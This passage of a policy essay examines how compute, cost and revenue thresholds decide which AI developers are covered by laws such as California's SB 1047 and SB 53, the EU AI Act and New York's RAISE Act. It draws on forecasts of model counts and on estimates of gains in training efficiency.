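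The reassurance also relied on the bill's "limited duty exemption," which the committee abolished later in June. Under the text thezvi was reading, a developer could claim the exemption by giving reasonable assurance that its model had no hazardous capabilities. Developers of models well behind the leaders could often have claimed it, so falling below the floor would have spared them little more than paperwork. Without the exemption, the floor determined whether a developer had the full set of duties or almost none.

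Foley pointed out that because the bill counted only compute, a developer near the $100 million floor could stay below it by spending money on better training data instead, and get a more accurate model without being covered. The narrow definition of cost that answers most of Midha's questions also makes this possible.

In his veto message, Governor Newsom (2024) objected that the bill focused on "only the most expensive and large-scale models", which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller ones proved as dangerous. He also objected that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He wanted the law to consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He did not mention the agency's power to change the compute threshold.

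Newsom faulted SB 1047 for leaving out small models, nearly the opposite of a16z's fear that the law would spread to small developers. The agency could not have fixed this by regulation, because the floor would have kept it from ever covering a dangerous model that cost $5 million to train. A law that covered such models, or that regulated every high-risk use of AI, would probably have applied to many more startups than SB 1047.

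## Fixed and adjustable thresholds after SB 1047

Newsom's veto left California without a compute threshold, but evidence since then shows how a fixed one would have worked over time. As training budgets grow, more models exceed any fixed threshold, but better training methods also let capable models stay below it.

### More models above the line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed various thresholds by the end of 2028. They projected the total computing power used for AI, estimated the share that would be used to train released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. When they published in April 2025, outside estimates put two public models above 10^26 operations and about 30 above 10^25. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

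| Year | Total above 10^25 by year's end | Total above 10^26 by year's end | New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

A fixed threshold covers a growing number of new models each year, whereas a threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run covers about the same number. Part of this contrast arises because the fixed-threshold columns are cumulative, while the last column counts only each year's new models. Even when new models are counted annually, the medians imply roughly 17 above 10^26 in 2026 and 34 in 2028, a doubling that would mean a lot of extra work for a regulator.

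This is better support for drift than a16z had in 2024. But the forecast counts models, so a company that releases five large ones appears five times. Kumar and Manning expected more developers to train at the largest scales, and cited xAI, Inflection and Mistral as recent arrivals. That was an assumption of the forecast, so the results can't show how many startups would cross the threshold.

The totals could be too low or too high. The database behind them leaves out lesser-known models, which biases the medians downwards. But the forecast also assumes that the computing power used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, which now looks high. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The forecast also assumes that companies put a rising share of their chips to work on AI, but this explains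 only part of the difference.

### Capable models below the line

Researchers measure progress in training methods by how much less compute a given level of performance requires each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k log F + b

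Here k is the gain in capability from extra compute, and b is the quality of the training methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families. Each family used a single training recipe, so mainly compute varied. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute required to reach a given capability C therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

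The estimate is very uncertain because the three families gave quite different values of k, and the resulting range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold reduction a year. At the central figure, matching a model that took 10^26 operations would require only 10^25 about fifteen months later. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, used a much slower rate in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, with efficiency doubling every 16 months. At that rate, the same tenfold fall would take nearly four and a half years.

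In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The company confirmed that this count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and follow instructions, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there pointed out that the largest Claude models may still have exceeded 10^26. Even so, a law that relied on a 10^26 threshold alone would not have covered several of the most capable models in the world.

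Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew that conclusion the same day. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that relying only on the 10^26 FLOPs threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

The disclosure also suggests that fewer models may exceed 10^26 than Kumar and Manning projected, and that those below it may be more capable than outsiders assumed. McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, and Kumar and Manning had only outside estimates for many of the models in their data.

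### Why efficiency is a reason to lower the number

The Assembly committee foresaw in 2024 that the threshold might need to be lowered as methods improved, and efficiency estimates since then suggest that a conscientious agency might have to lower it often. This is a stronger argument for expecting lower thresholds than the claim that regulators always widen their reach, because it doesn't assume that regulators want more power.

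The effect on smaller companies could be large. Take a startup whose biggest training run uses 10^24 operations, on a fixed budget that buys 1.4 times as much computing each year. With the threshold fixed at 10^26, the company would take almost fourteen years to reach it. If an agency cut the threshold sixfold every year to keep pace with efficiency, the company would be covered in a little over two. (A cost floor like SB 1047's would still exempt it.)

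Critics would call this threshold creep. Defenders would answer that if the startup had kept up with the best methods, its model would by then be about as capable as the ones the law was written for. Whether this is a fault in the law depends on whether the law was meant to cover dangerous models or large companies. SB 1047's supporters promised both, and they didn't have to choose while only large companies could build the most capable models.

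A developer, rather than a regulator, has since proposed a lower threshold. Anthropic backed 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, the California law that followed SB 1047. In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) recommended covering developers of models above 10^25 if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A draft federal bill followed. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described it as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

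David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, revived the creep objection in response. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he also argued on 30 November that 10^25 FLOPs is about a hundredth of the compute behind leading models, and that smaller developers would struggle more than rich laboratories to absorb compliance costs.

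Four days after Sacks made the comparison with leading models, Kaplan disclosed that some frontier-advancing models were below 10^26, so a threshold of 10^25 is much closer to the frontier than Sacks suggested. The prediction about Silicon Valley also depends on the company tests. If the bill keeps the framework's $500 million and $1 billion figures, a lower compute threshold will not affect a small startup.

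The worry about favouring rich laboratories is harder to dismiss, since Anthropic can afford the lawyers. McCandlish replied that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between 10^25 and 10^26. Outsiders can't check this while other laboratories keep their compute figures secret.

### Who may change the number

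The main laws and orders give the power to different bodies.

| Instrument | Compute threshold | Who may change it | Company test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | None | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Commerce Department | None | Revoked |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Legislature, after yearly recommendations | Over $500 million in revenue, for most duties | In force |

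The European Union's AI Act contains the closest current equivalent to the power in SB 1047 to adjust the threshold. Under Article 51(3), the Commission must amend the Act's threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, and cheaper hardware is usually a reason to raise it. The Article sets no minimum threshold. The Commission makes the change through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council of member states objects.

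The European Commission has less need to lower its threshold than California's agency would have had. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, though its developer may try to rebut this. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent, so it can deal with one small, dangerous model without extending the law to every other model of that size.

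Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force in September 2026. So the regulator with the broadest power of this kind has not lowered its threshold in the Act's first two years. This is weak evidence against the view that agencies lower thresholds whenever they can. It is weak because the European threshold began ten times lower than California's and the Commission gained its own enforcement powers over these models only in August 2026.

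President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department the most discretion. It told the department to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, with no limits on how far the compute threshold could move. Until the department did so, a threshold of 10^26 operations applied. The duties were lighter, though, since developers had to report on their models and tests but didn't need permission to release anything. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending both the threshold and the department's discretion under the order to change it.

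Whatever its merits as a reading of SB 1047, the creep objection prevailed in California's second attempt, SB 53. Early versions of the bill let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, later amendments removed this power "to address opposition concerns" and replaced it with an annual report to the Legislature. In July 2025, Assembly committee staff also proposed a minimum annual revenue of $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller startups, and later amendments raised it to $500 million.

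The enacted law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a "large frontier developer" as one that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A small company with a very large model would have some duties, but far fewer.

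The California Department of Technology must now recommend each year whether to update these definitions. Its first recommendation is due by 1 January 2027, the same date SB 1047's first threshold regulations would have been due. The digest of *SB 53* shows that the department is part of the Government Operations Agency, which would have issued those regulations under SB 1047. But the department can only advise, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* stresses that the California Legislature must adopt any change.

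That rules out creep by regulation but makes the law slow to change. Suppose the department recommends a lower threshold in January 2027, the Legislature passes it that autumn, and it takes effect in January 2028. The compute needed for a given capability would have fallen another sixfold in the meantime, on the central estimate from Ho and colleagues. The delay probably matters less under SB 53 than it would have under SB 1047, because SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish their safety practices and report incidents, so a wrong threshold means missing information. Under SB 1047, it could have meant an untested model on the market or a startup facing a full audit.

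New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The bill that a16z criticised in 2025 set thresholds by training cost, at $5 million for a model and $100 million for a developer's total spending. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the basis of amendments that brought it close to SB 53, including a $500 million revenue test. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) counts New York and Illinois among the states that SB 53 has inspired, and still treats the choice of which companies to cover as an open design question for California.

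### Thresholds that follow the largest model

A legislature could avoid both a fixed threshold and a regulator's discretion by writing a formula into the law. Kumar and Manning describe one version, in which a regulator identifies the largest existing model and, for the next three months, applies extra duties to any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. Nobody has to choose a new threshold, and companies that remain far behind the largest model don't become covered just because hardware gets cheaper.

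The stable count in Kumar and Manning's forecast is attractive to an agency with a fixed staff. But they accept that the case for it depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute scale or from its position relative to the leaders. SB 1047's cost floor raised the same question.

Kaplan's disclosure makes that question matter in practice. If the largest run was around 10^27, as Sacks's comparison implies, the formula would have set the threshold at 10^26 and excluded most of the year's Claude models. One company could also raise the threshold for everyone to 10^27 with a single run of 10^28, even if its methods were poor and the resulting model was no better than its rivals.

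The formula also depends on the size of the leader's largest training run, which laboratories generally keep secret. A developer can count its own operations but would have to get the leader's figure from the regulator. If the regulator relied on outside estimates that were too high, it would set the threshold too high. Mandatory confidential reporting could solve this, though someone would then have to decide which companies must report.

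### Tests of the company

a16z eventually offered lawmakers an alternative of its own. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner, and Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, argue that laws should preferably regulate harmful uses, but that if a law must exempt small companies, revenue separates them from large ones better than compute or training costs do.

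Appenzeller calls any compute number written into law "a time bomb", because chips have become about a thousand times faster in ten years. This concern holds up over the long run. A single Nvidia H100 chip, at its quoted speed of four quadrillion operations a second, would need nearly 800 years to perform 10^26 operations. A chip a thousand times faster would need less than ten months. A hobbyist might then exceed the threshold at home, which Appenzeller considers absurd. The threshold would certainly be hard to enforce. But a decade of better methods would probably make the hobbyist's model far more capable than anything that existed when California chose the number, so it isn't obvious that the law should ignore it.

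Perault found a different kind of creep in thresholds based on a company's total training costs. Some proposals set no period over which to add up the spending, so a company that trained modest models every year would eventually pass $100 million without ever training a large one. SB 1047 avoided this by applying its threshold to each model separately.

Many startups further train openly released models, often without knowing how much compute the original training took. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning along with the original training. If a startup must include another company's operations in its total, it could exceed 10^26 operations without knowing. The heavier duties also depend on revenue, which a startup does know, and most startups earn too little for those duties to apply either way.

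a16z is not fully satisfied with revenue either. Appenzeller cites a company that reached annual revenue of $500 million about fifteen months after it began selling a product, with only tens of employees, and the firm complains that SB 53 would put such a company in the same category as Google and Microsoft. The example is weaker than it looks. The company had reached a "run rate", which projects a year's revenue from a short recent period, whereas SB 53 counts gross revenue over the preceding calendar year. It would also have to train a model above 10^26, and many companies sell AI products without doing that. Perault concedes that some lawmakers would be happy with the result anyway, since a company earning that much can hire a lawyer.

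The more serious objection is that revenue measures whether a company can afford to comply, but a model can be dangerous before it earns anything. A lab with billions from investors and no product could train one of the world's largest models and avoid most of SB 53's requirements. Anthropic's framework addresses this by accepting $1 billion in annual research spending as an alternative to the revenue test. An earlier Anthropic proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, suggested similar figures, including a revenue threshold of about $100 million, and called for periodic reviews.

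A spending test can also miss efficient developers because they spend less. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling about sixfold a year, a laboratory could build a dangerous model for much less than $1 billion. The legislature would then face pressure to lower the dollar threshold, as it now does with the compute threshold. Anthropic's framework allows for this by suggesting that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense, which would revive the idea behind SB 1047's abandoned similar-performance clause.
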